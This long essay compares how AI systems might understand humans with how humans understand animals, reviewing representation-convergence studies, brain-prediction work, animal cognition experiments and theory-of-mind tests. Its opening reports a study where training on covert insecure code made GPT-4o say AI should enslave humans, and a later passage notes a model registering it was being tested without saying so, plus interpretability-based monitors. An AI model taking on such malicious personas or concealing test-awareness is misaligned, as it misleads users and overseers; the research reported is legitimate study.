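An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025 fits this account. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes that the code's author didn't mention to the user. The model began to give malicious answers on subjects other than code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions. When the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a class, the model didn't change in this way, so the code alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that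 the first kind of training made the model more likely to take on the character of someone who would sabotage a stranger's program, and in human writing such people tend to have other vices.

The same year, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic looked for character traits inside models. They had a model answer questions under instructions to be evil and again under instructions not to be, then subtracted its average internal activity in the second case from that in the first. Adding the difference to the model's activity made it act evil without being told to. Measuring how far training moved a model in this direction also helped predict how its behaviour would change. The method also worked for flattery and making up facts.

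These are good reasons to expect an AI assistant's behaviour to make sense in human terms, but they are weaker evidence about whatever produces the assistant's character. A human actor who plays a swindler is still a particular person offstage, and nobody knows whether a language model has anything comparable. People may therefore be dealing with a human-like character produced by an unfamiliar kind of system.

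### Likeness without a shared origin

Evolution has often produced similar abilities in distant relatives. The last common ancestor of crows and apes lived about 320 million years ago. Birds don't have the six-layered cortex that apes rely on for much of their thinking, yet some crows, like some apes, make tools and solve problems that take several steps. Octopuses have eyes with a lens and a retina, much like ours, although our common ancestor had nothing so complex.

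Some of these likenesses extend to AI. Andreas Nieder's research group studied monkey brain cells that each respond most strongly to a particular number of items, such as three dots. In 2015 Helen Ditz and Nieder found similar cells in crows, and in 2019 Nieder and other colleagues found similar units in an artificial network trained only to recognise objects in photographs. But in 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found such units in untrained networks. This likeness may therefore come from how layered networks combine signals rather than from solving the same problem.

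The octopus also shows that convergence can be partial. Its eyes resemble ours, but most of its neurons are in its arms. This may be because there are few good ways to form an image but many to control a body.

In *Zoom In*, a 2020 article, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues claimed that analogous features and circuits form in different artificial neural networks doing different tasks. For example, many vision networks develop detectors for edges at particular angles, as animals' visual systems do.

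Huh and colleagues extended this idea to models that learn from different kinds of data. They hypothesized that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of the world behind their data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog is running" are like two shadows of the same dog.

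Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models that do more tasks have less room to differ. Larger models are also more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. And neural networks tend towards simple solutions, larger ones more strongly, so extra size shouldn't lead them to different, needlessly complicated ones.

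### Measuring the likeness

A representation is a list of numbers for each item, and two models may use lists of different lengths, so nobody can compare the numbers directly. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They gave pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, found the $k$ items that each model placed closest to item $i$, and counted how many were the same. For $n$ items, the score is

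$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours. Suppose the vision model places a violin closest to a cello, a guitar and a wooden spoon, while the language model places it closest to a cello, a guitar and a concert hall. They share two neighbours out of three, so the violin scores 0.67.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks were more alike. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models. But this agreement reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

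Later tests have narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can appear more alike even if they have nothing in common. Larger models represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which increases chance resemblance under many measures. Models with more layers also give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The study corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which items were matched between models and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend towards a shared overall arrangement largely disappeared. Models still had the same items as neighbours, but the distances between items no longer matched.

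Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that even this agreement is rough. Huh and colleagues had used only 1,024 captioned pictures, so an item's nearest neighbour might not be very similar to it. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model might now find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models agreed much better in the same test, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall.

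The two kinds of model still agreed on broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Longer captions improved the match, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models also did not follow the trend Huh and colleagues had found.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers more support for the hypothesis. The researchers linked all the items in each model into a single network, using the shortest possible total length of links, and compared which pairs were linked in each of two models. After Gröger's correction, agreement still generally rose with the models' capacity, so it isn't limited to small neighbourhoods. It weakened when the links' lengths also had to match. The models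 seem to be more alike in which items go together than in the exact distances between them.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation. Even a real match between two patterns doesn't establish that they represent the same thing, because what a pattern represents also depends on how the system uses it.

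Two models could also agree closely with each other and still be unlike people. People took the photographs and wrote the captions that the models learned from, usually choosing things that interested them, so the models may agree partly because their data reflects those choices. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often set out to build human-like systems, which could lead models to converge on human-like intelligence even if other kinds are possible.

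### Predicting brain activity

Comparing models with brains avoids the first of these problems. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the representation that models converge on, larger and more competent models should match brains better.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity in people reading or listening to language. They fitted a formula that predicted brain activity from a model's internal activity, then tested it on language they hadn't used for the fitting. For one set of brain scans, the best models predicted nearly 100 per cent of the variation that wasn't noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better.

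Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that such scores can be misleading. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring moments look alike. If researchers randomly split the moments between fitting and testing, a formula can score well based only on which moments were close together. A simple feature that captured only this closeness in time outperformed the language models. Sentence length and position explained the results for untrained models, which had scored surprisingly well in the earlier work.

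In a more demanding test published in 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues scanned five people reading 1,000 sentences and used GPT-2 XL to build a formula that predicts how strongly the brain's language areas will respond to a sentence. They used the formula to pick new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses, and the sentences did so in other people. The formula had therefore captured something real about how brains respond to language, but a model can contain the information that the brain responds to without processing it in the same way.

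### Centaur and human choices

Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a model meant to predict what people do, in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 language model on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The experiments included gambling, memory and learning tasks.

They then tested Centaur on people whose choices it hadn't seen. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of

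$$e^{-0.44} \approx 0.64$$

or 64 per cent. The other two figures correspond to about 57 and 56 per cent. Centaur also coped with some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story with magic carpets in place of spaceships.

Critics objected that Centaur predicts human behavior without working like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a short-term memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions to tell the model which option to choose. It often did not follow them and instead gave the answers people had given to the original task, so it may have been relying on statistical clues rather than understanding the task.

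Llama's score is arguably better evidence for inheritance than Centaur's. Nobody had trained Llama on this collection of choices, yet it predicted them almost as well as the psychologists' specialised models. Its input included each person's earlier choices in the experiment, which helps, but its ability to use them must have come from ordinary pretraining.

### Human-like object concepts

Changde Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models sort everyday objects as people do. They repeatedly showed two models three objects and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million choices covering 1,854 objects. One model worked from words, while the other, Gemini Pro Vision, could also use pictures. From the choices, the researchers calculated 66 dimensions along which each model seemed to compare objects. Many were easy to name, such as being an animal or being food, and they resembled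 the dimensions found in people's choices. Gemini Pro Vision's dimensions also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

However, two systems can both have a dimension that researchers would label "animal" and still differ in which pictures they place there. Florian Mahner and colleagues applied a similar method to an image-recognition network the same year. Many of its dimensions also looked human-like at first, but the network relied more on visual properties, while people relied more on what the objects were. Du's language models were also more likely to resemble people because they were trained on human language, which already sorts objects into human categories.

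### Neurons that people can understand

For several years, the evidence seemed to show few recognisable ideas inside AI, as people might expect if its inner workings were completely foreign. Some artificial neurons, the small units that each combine many numbers into one, responded to unrelated things. The most famous example reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks pack concepts together more or less arbitrarily.

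In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was largely a misreading. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job if one counts their positive and negative activity separately. The way a neuron developed can explain many of the odd combinations it detects. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata calls the estimate preliminary and says it depends on what counts as one job.

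His colleagues tested the idea on a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents write short descriptions of what its neurons do. Given a description, another model could predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy when the comparison passages were random text. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

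In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the critic inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent figure, so these results don't refute it, but understanding each neuron is much easier than understanding how a few hundred thousand of them work together.

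*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron added the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Anyone can understand this grouping, but few people would organise their knowledge that way, so a neuron can be intelligible to people without representing a concept they use.

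Other researchers translate a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from that description alone. They judged the description by how closely the rebuilt pattern matched the original. They found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 had registered that it was being tested but hadn't said so. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools of this kind now underlie monitors that Anthropic uses, but aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

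This is evidence that words can capture much of what goes on inside a model. It can't show that they capture all of it, because the method puts everything into human language and loses whatever doesn't fit.

### Whether the same answers need the same mechanism

Success at a single task proves little about the mechanism behind it, as Claude's unusual way of adding 36 and 59 shows. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues gave a more striking example in 2025 when they compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One had evolved on a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked, and the other had been trained in the ordinary way to copy the finished picture. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or close an eye, while similar changes in the trained network mostly distorted the whole picture.

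Huh and colleagues could answer that drawing one skull is an easy task with many solutions. If two systems agree across thousands of tasks, they are less likely to work in completely different ways. But by the same reasoning, AI could become less like us. A system that does everything people can do, and also proves theorems that no person could, has to meet demands that the human brain doesn't, so the solutions open to it may not include ours.

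### Whether reinforcement learning will make AI less human

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton expect AI to outgrow human ways of thinking. They point out that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. They argue that to get beyond the assumptions of its time, an AI has to act in the world and observe the results. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect systems that learn from experience to find better ones.

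There are early signs that AI reasoning may become harder for people to follow. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first studying worked examples of reasoning. Its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That could also make its thinking harder to follow, though people also solve many problems without putting the steps into words.

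Other findings suggest that reinforcement learning mostly builds on what models learned in pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that it made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but that the original models could solve at least as many problems if given enough attempts. They studied the relatively short reinforcement learning of early 2025, and much longer training might take a model further from its starting point. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that further training reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining, although they studied models trained to have hidden or harmful behaviour, not to reason.

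A system that learned entirely from experience, as AlphaZero did with chess, would miss most of what chatbots now learn from human writing. But it would learn from the consequences of its own actions, as animals do and today's chatbots mostly don't, so it might end up less like a human writer and more like an animal.

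## How far humans understand the minds of animals

People have hunted, bred and lived with animals for thousands of years, but they understand some things about animal minds much better than others. Understanding an animal's mind can mean predicting what it will do, explaining the mechanism behind its behavior, or knowing what its experience is like. A farmer can predict a sheepdog's next move without knowing anything about its brain, while a brain scientist who can explain the move might still not know how it feels to the dog.

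### What it is like to be a bat

The philosopher Nagel (1974) makes the best-known argument that science may be unable to explain experience in *What is it like to be a bat?* He holds that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. He assumes that bats are conscious because they are mammals. Most bats perceive the world mainly by echolocation, shrieking and using the echoes to judge the distance, size, shape and texture of objects. No human sense works like this, and Nagel sees no reason to think that echolocation feels like anything people can experience or imagine.

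Nagel wants to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Someone who imagines having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day would learn only what it would be like for a *person* to behave like a bat.

Even a complete description of a bat from the outside, including every fact about its brain, might omit what echolocation is like for the bat. Science usually advances by relying less on any particular point of view. A Martian who couldn't see could still understand lightning, because there is more to lightning than how it looks to people. But an experience seems to be tied to the point of view of the creature that has it, so a description that leaves out this point of view leaves out the experience too.

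Nagel concludes that nobody yet understands how experience could be physical, not that it is non-physical. He also allows that people might partly understand another creature's experience. Some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and he suggests that someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine what a bat's sonar is like. He ends by proposing an "objective phenomenology", which would describe the structure of an experience in terms that a creature without it could understand. His argument depends on the concepts people have now, so we can't infer from it how much a better science would still leave out.

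### The world of a tick

Decades before Nagel, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll found a way to study an animal's world without imagining how it feels. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he used the German word *Umwelt*, or environment, for everything an animal perceives and everything it does.

*A Stroll through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, an earlier translation of the same book, describes a blind, deaf female tick waiting on a twig. When she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of mammals give off, she drops. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot and burrows in to drink. If it is cold, she has missed and climbs back up. The mammal's colour, shape and voice are not part of her Umwelt.

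Experiments can test and correct an account like this. Von Uexküll reports that ticks drink any liquid of the right temperature through an artificial membrane, so taste can't be guiding them. Later researchers found that many ticks also respond to carbon dioxide in an animal's breath. But von Uexküll says he doesn't ask how butyric acid smells to the tick. According to Feiten's *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, von Uexküll placed each creature's world of experience beyond the reach of science. Knowing which signals matter to a tick therefore doesn't answer Nagel's question.

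### If a lion could talk

An animal that could speak might still be unable to tell us about its mind. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it." *Understanding the Lion for Real* (Sandis, 2025) suggests that this is one of Wittgenstein's most quoted and least understood remarks.

*God, Lions, and Englishwomen* (Schroeder, 2018) discusses several readings of Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. The zoologist Marc Bekoff takes the remark as a claim about lions and thinks it is false, because people who watch lions can learn what they communicate. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker take it to mean that lions live too differently from us for any noise they make to count as speech, so a talking lion in a story is really a human in a lion's shape. Hanjo Glock takes it to mean that we could never learn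 a lion language.

Schroeder argues that Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that understanding someone means seeing what goes on inside them. A male lion that takes over a pride may kill the cubs his predecessor fathered. If he told us beforehand that he was going to, we would know what he was thinking, but the killing would seem just as strange. Wittgenstein makes the same point about people in neighbouring remarks, where he says that a traveller can master a country's language and still find its people a mystery.

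This reading fits the context best, and it means the remark doesn't simply repeat Nagel's point. Biologists can explain that the lion kills the cubs because their mothers then become ready to mate again sooner and he can father cubs of his own, but most people still couldn't imagine wanting to do it.

### The horse that seemed to count

In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to think. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reports tests in which the questioner only sometimes knew the answer.

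| Test | Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | Questioner knew the number | 98% of 42 |
| | Nobody present knew it | 8% of 49 |
| Tapping a requested number while wearing large blinders | Hans could see the questioner | 89% of 56 |
| | Hans couldn't see the questioner | 6% of 35 |

Hans evidently needed to see someone who knew the answer. Pfungst noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, to watch the hoof, and that Hans then began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they raised their heads a little without meaning to, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20.

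Researchers learned from this that a correct answer doesn't show how an animal found it, and that the people running a test can give the answer away without knowing it. The tests also unexpectedly showed that Hans could respond to movements so small that close observers who didn't know about them never noticed them.

### How much to read into behaviour

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, against explaining an animal's action by a "higher" mental ability when a "lower" one is enough. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes Morgan's own dog, which opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog could seem to understand latches, but it had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned that this opened the gate.

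Many researchers treat Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations, although Morgan warned that simplicity is not a reliable sign of truth. It is also often unclear which explanation is simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of chimpanzees that seem to know what others can see or want. They may have some grasp of other minds, or they may have learned rules about behaviour, but the second explanation needs a separate rule for each experiment. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call preferred the first because it accounts for all the results together.

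In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist de Waal (1997) thought that the fear of treating animals as human had gone too far. He coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to human-like characteristics in animals, or animal-like ones in ourselves. Georgia, a chimpanzee he knew, would fill her mouth with water when visitors approached, mingle casually with the other chimpanzees, for minutes if necessary, and then spray the visitors. De Waal argued that when two closely related species act alike, the simplest assumption is that their mental processes are similar too.

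De Waal's argument is strong for apes but weaker for crows and octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours. He recognised that even close relatives can mislead us. A grinning rhesus monkey, for example, looks delighted but is signalling submission. He therefore wanted researchers to use human terms such as "deception" to form hypotheses and then test them.

People also see minds where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and almost everyone described it in human terms, such as chasing and fighting.

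### What scrub jays remember

California scrub jays hide food and come back for it. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used this habit to test whether the birds remember what they hid, where and when. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, explains that the jays were hand-raised, so the researchers could control what the birds learned about whether food goes bad.

The birds hid wax worms, which they preferred, and peanuts in different parts of a tray. They could search for the food either 4 or 124 hours later. One group had learned that worms go bad over the longer delay, while the other had always found them fresh.

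| What the jays had learned | Where they mainly searched after 4 hours | After 124 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Worms go bad | Worm sites | Peanut sites |
| Worms stay fresh | Worm sites | Worm sites |

The researchers removed all the food before the test, so the birds couldn't find it by smell or by the look of the sand. The second group's behavior shows that jays don't forget where worms are, or lose interest in them, after five days. In later experiments, the birds hid worms 120 hours before or after the peanuts, which showed that they weren't judging by how familiar the trays seemed.

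The "when" is the most important part. *Episodic memory in animals?* points out that simple association can explain knowing what is where, as when a rat learns that one lever gives water and another gives food. The jays also had to take account of how long ago they had hidden each food. According to *Why might animals remember?*, if they find that one kind of food has decayed at an unexpected rate, they change their predictions about other hidden items of that kind. They also remember which birds were watching when they hid their food.

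Researchers call this memory "episodic-like". *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* explains that the psychologist Endel Tulving came to define true episodic memory as consciously re-experiencing a past event. The experiment shows that jays have the information such a memory would contain, but it doesn't show that they relive burying the worm.

### When a failed test is a bad test

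The chimpanzees in that study failed a what-where-when task, although they found the rewards by associating them with places. The task may have suited jays better, because jays depend on hidden food that may spoil, while chimpanzees don't store food this way. It would therefore be rash to conclude that jays have better memories than chimpanzees.

The mirror test is more disputed. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees several days to get used to a mirror, then anaesthetised them and put odourless red dye on an eyebrow and an ear. After waking, they rarely touched the marks until they saw a mirror, then touched them often. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror didn't do this. Gallup concluded that the experienced animals recognised themselves.

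Elephants failed an early version of the test in 1989, with a mirror that was small for an elephant and outside their enclosure. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants a mirror 2.5 metres square that they could walk up to and touch. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross on her head that she could see only in the mirror. She ignored an invisible mark on the other side of her head, so she wasn't just responding to the feel of the paint.

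Suppose a third of elephants that recognise themselves would bother to touch the mark, and none of the others would. If someone starts with even odds that an elephant recognises itself and it then fails the test, the probability is still

$$\frac{\frac{2}{3}}{\frac{2}{3} + 1} = 40\%$$

The failure has lowered the probability by only ten percentage points.

Animals may also fail the mirror test because vision isn't their main sense. Dogs usually ignore marks in a mirror, but Alexandra Horowitz found in 2017 that they sniffed their own urine for longer when someone had added another smell to it. Even human children can fail. In 2011 Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported that only 2 of 82 Kenyan children aged between 18 months and 6 years touched or removed a mark. Many of them just stood still and stared, but this doesn't mean that six-year-olds don't know who they are.

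Passing the mirror test is hard to interpret too. Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported in 2019 that cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off other fish, scraped their throats after seeing a brown mark there in a mirror. In a later study the fish ignored blue and green marks, perhaps because only the brown ones looked like parasites. Gallup doubts that the fish recognise themselves. The fish may connect the reflection with their own bodies without having anything like a human idea of the self.

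### What sperm whales' clicks might mean

Sperm whales exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from whales in the eastern Caribbean. They identified 18 rhythms and 5 tempos, and found that whales sometimes add an extra click or gradually lengthen and shorten successive codas. Whales calling together often matched each other's changes in length. Sharma and colleagues called this system of combinable features a "phonetic alphabet".

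They showed that codas vary in more ways than researchers had realised and could therefore carry more information, but not that whales use all of this variety to communicate, or what any coda means. Music also combines rhythms and tempos in many ways without each combination having a meaning. In 2025 Gašper Beguš and colleagues described two patterns in the sound of the clicks and compared them to the vowels *a* and *i*, but the difference they measured may not matter to whales.

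There is better evidence that signature codas help whales tell their own clan from others, much as an accent might. Taylor Hersh and colleagues found in 2022 that Pacific whale clans had more distinct signature codas where their territories overlapped more.

Researchers can study what a call means to animals by playing it to them and watching what they do. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded alarm calls to wild vervet monkeys when no predator was near. The monkeys tended to run up into trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. This is much harder with sperm whales because they spend most of their time far below the surface, so researchers often can't see whether or how they respond.

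### Prediction, mechanism and experience

People are best at predicting behaviour, at least for animals they can observe closely and in situations they have studied. They can predict where a trained jay will search after five days, but not what a sperm whale will do when it hears a particular coda.

Explanations of mechanisms are patchier. Bats are among the better cases. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second and has to go out and back, so an echo that returns after 10 milliseconds comes from an object

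$$\frac{343 \times 0.01}{2} \approx 1.7 \text{ metres}$$

away. In 1979 William O'Neill and Nobuo Suga found cells in the brains of moustached bats that respond most strongly to particular delays between call and echo, and so to particular distances. But even a complete wiring diagram doesn't explain everything an animal does. Researchers published one for a tiny worm with 302 nerve cells in 1986, and they are still working out how those cells produce its behaviour.

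Humans know least about what animals experience, though they aren't completely ignorant of it. In 2000 T. C. Danbury and colleagues let chickens choose between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy ones, and the lamest ate the most. This is good evidence that lameness hurts them and that the drug relieves the pain. The experiment shows very little about how the pain feels to a chicken, and nobody has found an experiment that would show this.

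## Whether AI stands to humans as humans stand to animals

People compare AI's relation to humans with humans' relation to animals in two ways, often without distinguishing them. The first is that AI has never lived as a human, so it may know us only from the outside, as we know bats. The second is that a superintelligence might be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees or ants, and we might then be unable to understand it.

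Either comparison could hold without the other. A chess program plays chess far better than we do but has no information about people, while a language model with detailed knowledge of people might be no more intelligent than they are.

### Guessing what people believe

Humans are better at predicting what animals will do than at explaining why they do it or knowing what they experience. The same seems true of AI's knowledge of humans. The AI model Centaur, for instance, predicted people's choices better than models that psychologists had designed for the purpose.

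Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, helps us predict what they will do. Psychologists test it with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she will expect chocolate. Most three-year-olds get questions about such stories wrong.

In 2024 the psychologist Michal Kosinski published results for 40 such tasks. Each had a false-belief story, three versions in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model got credit for a task only if it answered correctly on all eight stories. The oldest models solved none of the tasks and ChatGPT's early-2023 model solved 20 per cent, but GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds do.

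Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 why the control stories matter. When he made Sam's bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would think it held chocolate. Its answer seemed to follow the usual pattern of such stories rather than what Sam could see.

Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs and hints, but worse at recognising a faux pas, such as calling someone's curtains horrible without knowing that she has just bought them. It identified the remark as hurtful but didn't give a definite answer on whether the speaker had known. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it usually chose correctly. Llama 2 did better than people on this one test, apparently because it tended to say that the speaker hadn't known, whatever the story, and that was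 the correct answer.

Knowing what someone believes is of little use unless it informs a prediction or an action. In 2024 Yuling Gu and colleagues tested whether models could make such predictions, using stories like the one about Mary and the mouldy crisps. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that Mary didn't know about the mould, but it correctly predicted what such characters would do only 49.5 per cent of the time. Prompts that repeated its own answer and told it to consider beliefs before predicting raised this to 93.5 per cent. In 2025 Matthew Riemer and colleagues found that open models could sometimes predict a partner's moves in a game but still respond badly to them, even when the partner followed a very simple pattern.

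*CogToM* (2026) tested 22 models, up to GPT-5.1. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models can give someone a particular belief by planning and acting, not just by talking. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that only about a third of 41 open models were sensitive to what a character knew, although larger models did better. None of the models fully accounted for how people answered.

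According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), most researchers doubt that language models have theory of mind. Researchers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman pointed out in 2025 that some ask whether models give the same answers as people, while others ask whether models reach those answers in the same way. Only the first question matters for prediction, and GPT-4's answers were already close to people's in familiar kinds of story. Most of these studies used models weaker than the best of late 2026, so those models' failures are poor evidence of what AI can't do now.

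### What a flower smells like in words

AI's lack of a body should matter most for what people know through their bodies. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,400 words that people had already rated on 18 dimensions. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, weren't directly about the senses or movement. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, including the sense of what is going on inside the body. The other five measured how much they experience it by moving their legs, hands, mouth, torso or head.

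The researchers gave four models much the same instructions and compared their ratings with those of individual people. People don't agree perfectly about, for example, how much they experience a flower by touch, so the fair standard for a model is how well people agree with one another. The table shows the number of dimensions on which there was no good evidence that a model fell short of that standard.

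| Model | Other dimensions (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone captures much of what people know about concepts, but little of what depends on the body, especially on movement. They suggest that people may seldom write about their movements, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on moving. More text and video could fill the gap in the first case, but in the second a model might have to learn by moving a robot.

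GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from pictures as well as text, and they improved on GPT-3.5 and PaLM most in dimensions related to vision. Pictures can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini still fell short of the human standard on every sense. GPT-4 was also a stronger model than GPT-3.5 in general, and it came very close to the human standard even on taste, which has almost nothing to do with how things look. A system that has never eaten can therefore learn a good deal about which words people connect with eating. All four models are now old, so the gaps may now be smaller.

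The models were instructed to judge how *people* would rate a word, so a good score shows knowledge of human judgements but doesn't show that the model has anything like the smell of a rose in mind.

### Whether testimony can replace experience

The comparison with bats fails because bats can't describe their experiences in words. People know about bats' lives only from watching them, experimenting on them and examining their brains. A language model was trained on billions of pages in which people describe being cold, jealous or in love, and its users can answer its questions.

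| | Humans studying bats | AI studying humans |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Observation and experiments | The same, plus people's own accounts |
| Mechanism | Partial knowledge from biology | Much the same science that humans have |
| Experience | Inferences from behaviour and brains | Detailed descriptions, but perhaps no experience to compare them with |

Blind people show how much people can learn from testimony. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a girl named Kelli, who had been blind since infancy. When someone told her to look up, she reached up with her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds turned their faces upwards. But she understood that other people could see things from a distance and couldn't see through a barrier. Blind adults can also learn which colours sighted people find similar.

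This is close to the "objective phenomenology" that Nagel hoped for. But a description of the structure of an experience may still leave something out. The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby was born completely colour-blind. He knew the physics of colour and the workings of the eye thoroughly, but wrote that none of it helped him understand what colours are really like.

Kelli and Nordby also had a lot of related experience to build on. Kelli could compare seeing with touching, and Nordby could see shades of grey. People describe an unfamiliar taste by comparing it with a familiar one. If today's AI has no experiences, as Seth suspects, it has nothing to compare with ours, and it is in a worse position to understand them than we are to understand a bat's, since we at least know what hearing is like. If it does have experiences, nobody knows whether they are similar enough to ours for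 our descriptions to help.

So testimony can replace shared experience for many purposes, but perhaps not for knowing what an experience is like. AI could still deal well with people without that knowledge, just as a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can recognise one, predict how the patient will behave and relieve the pain.

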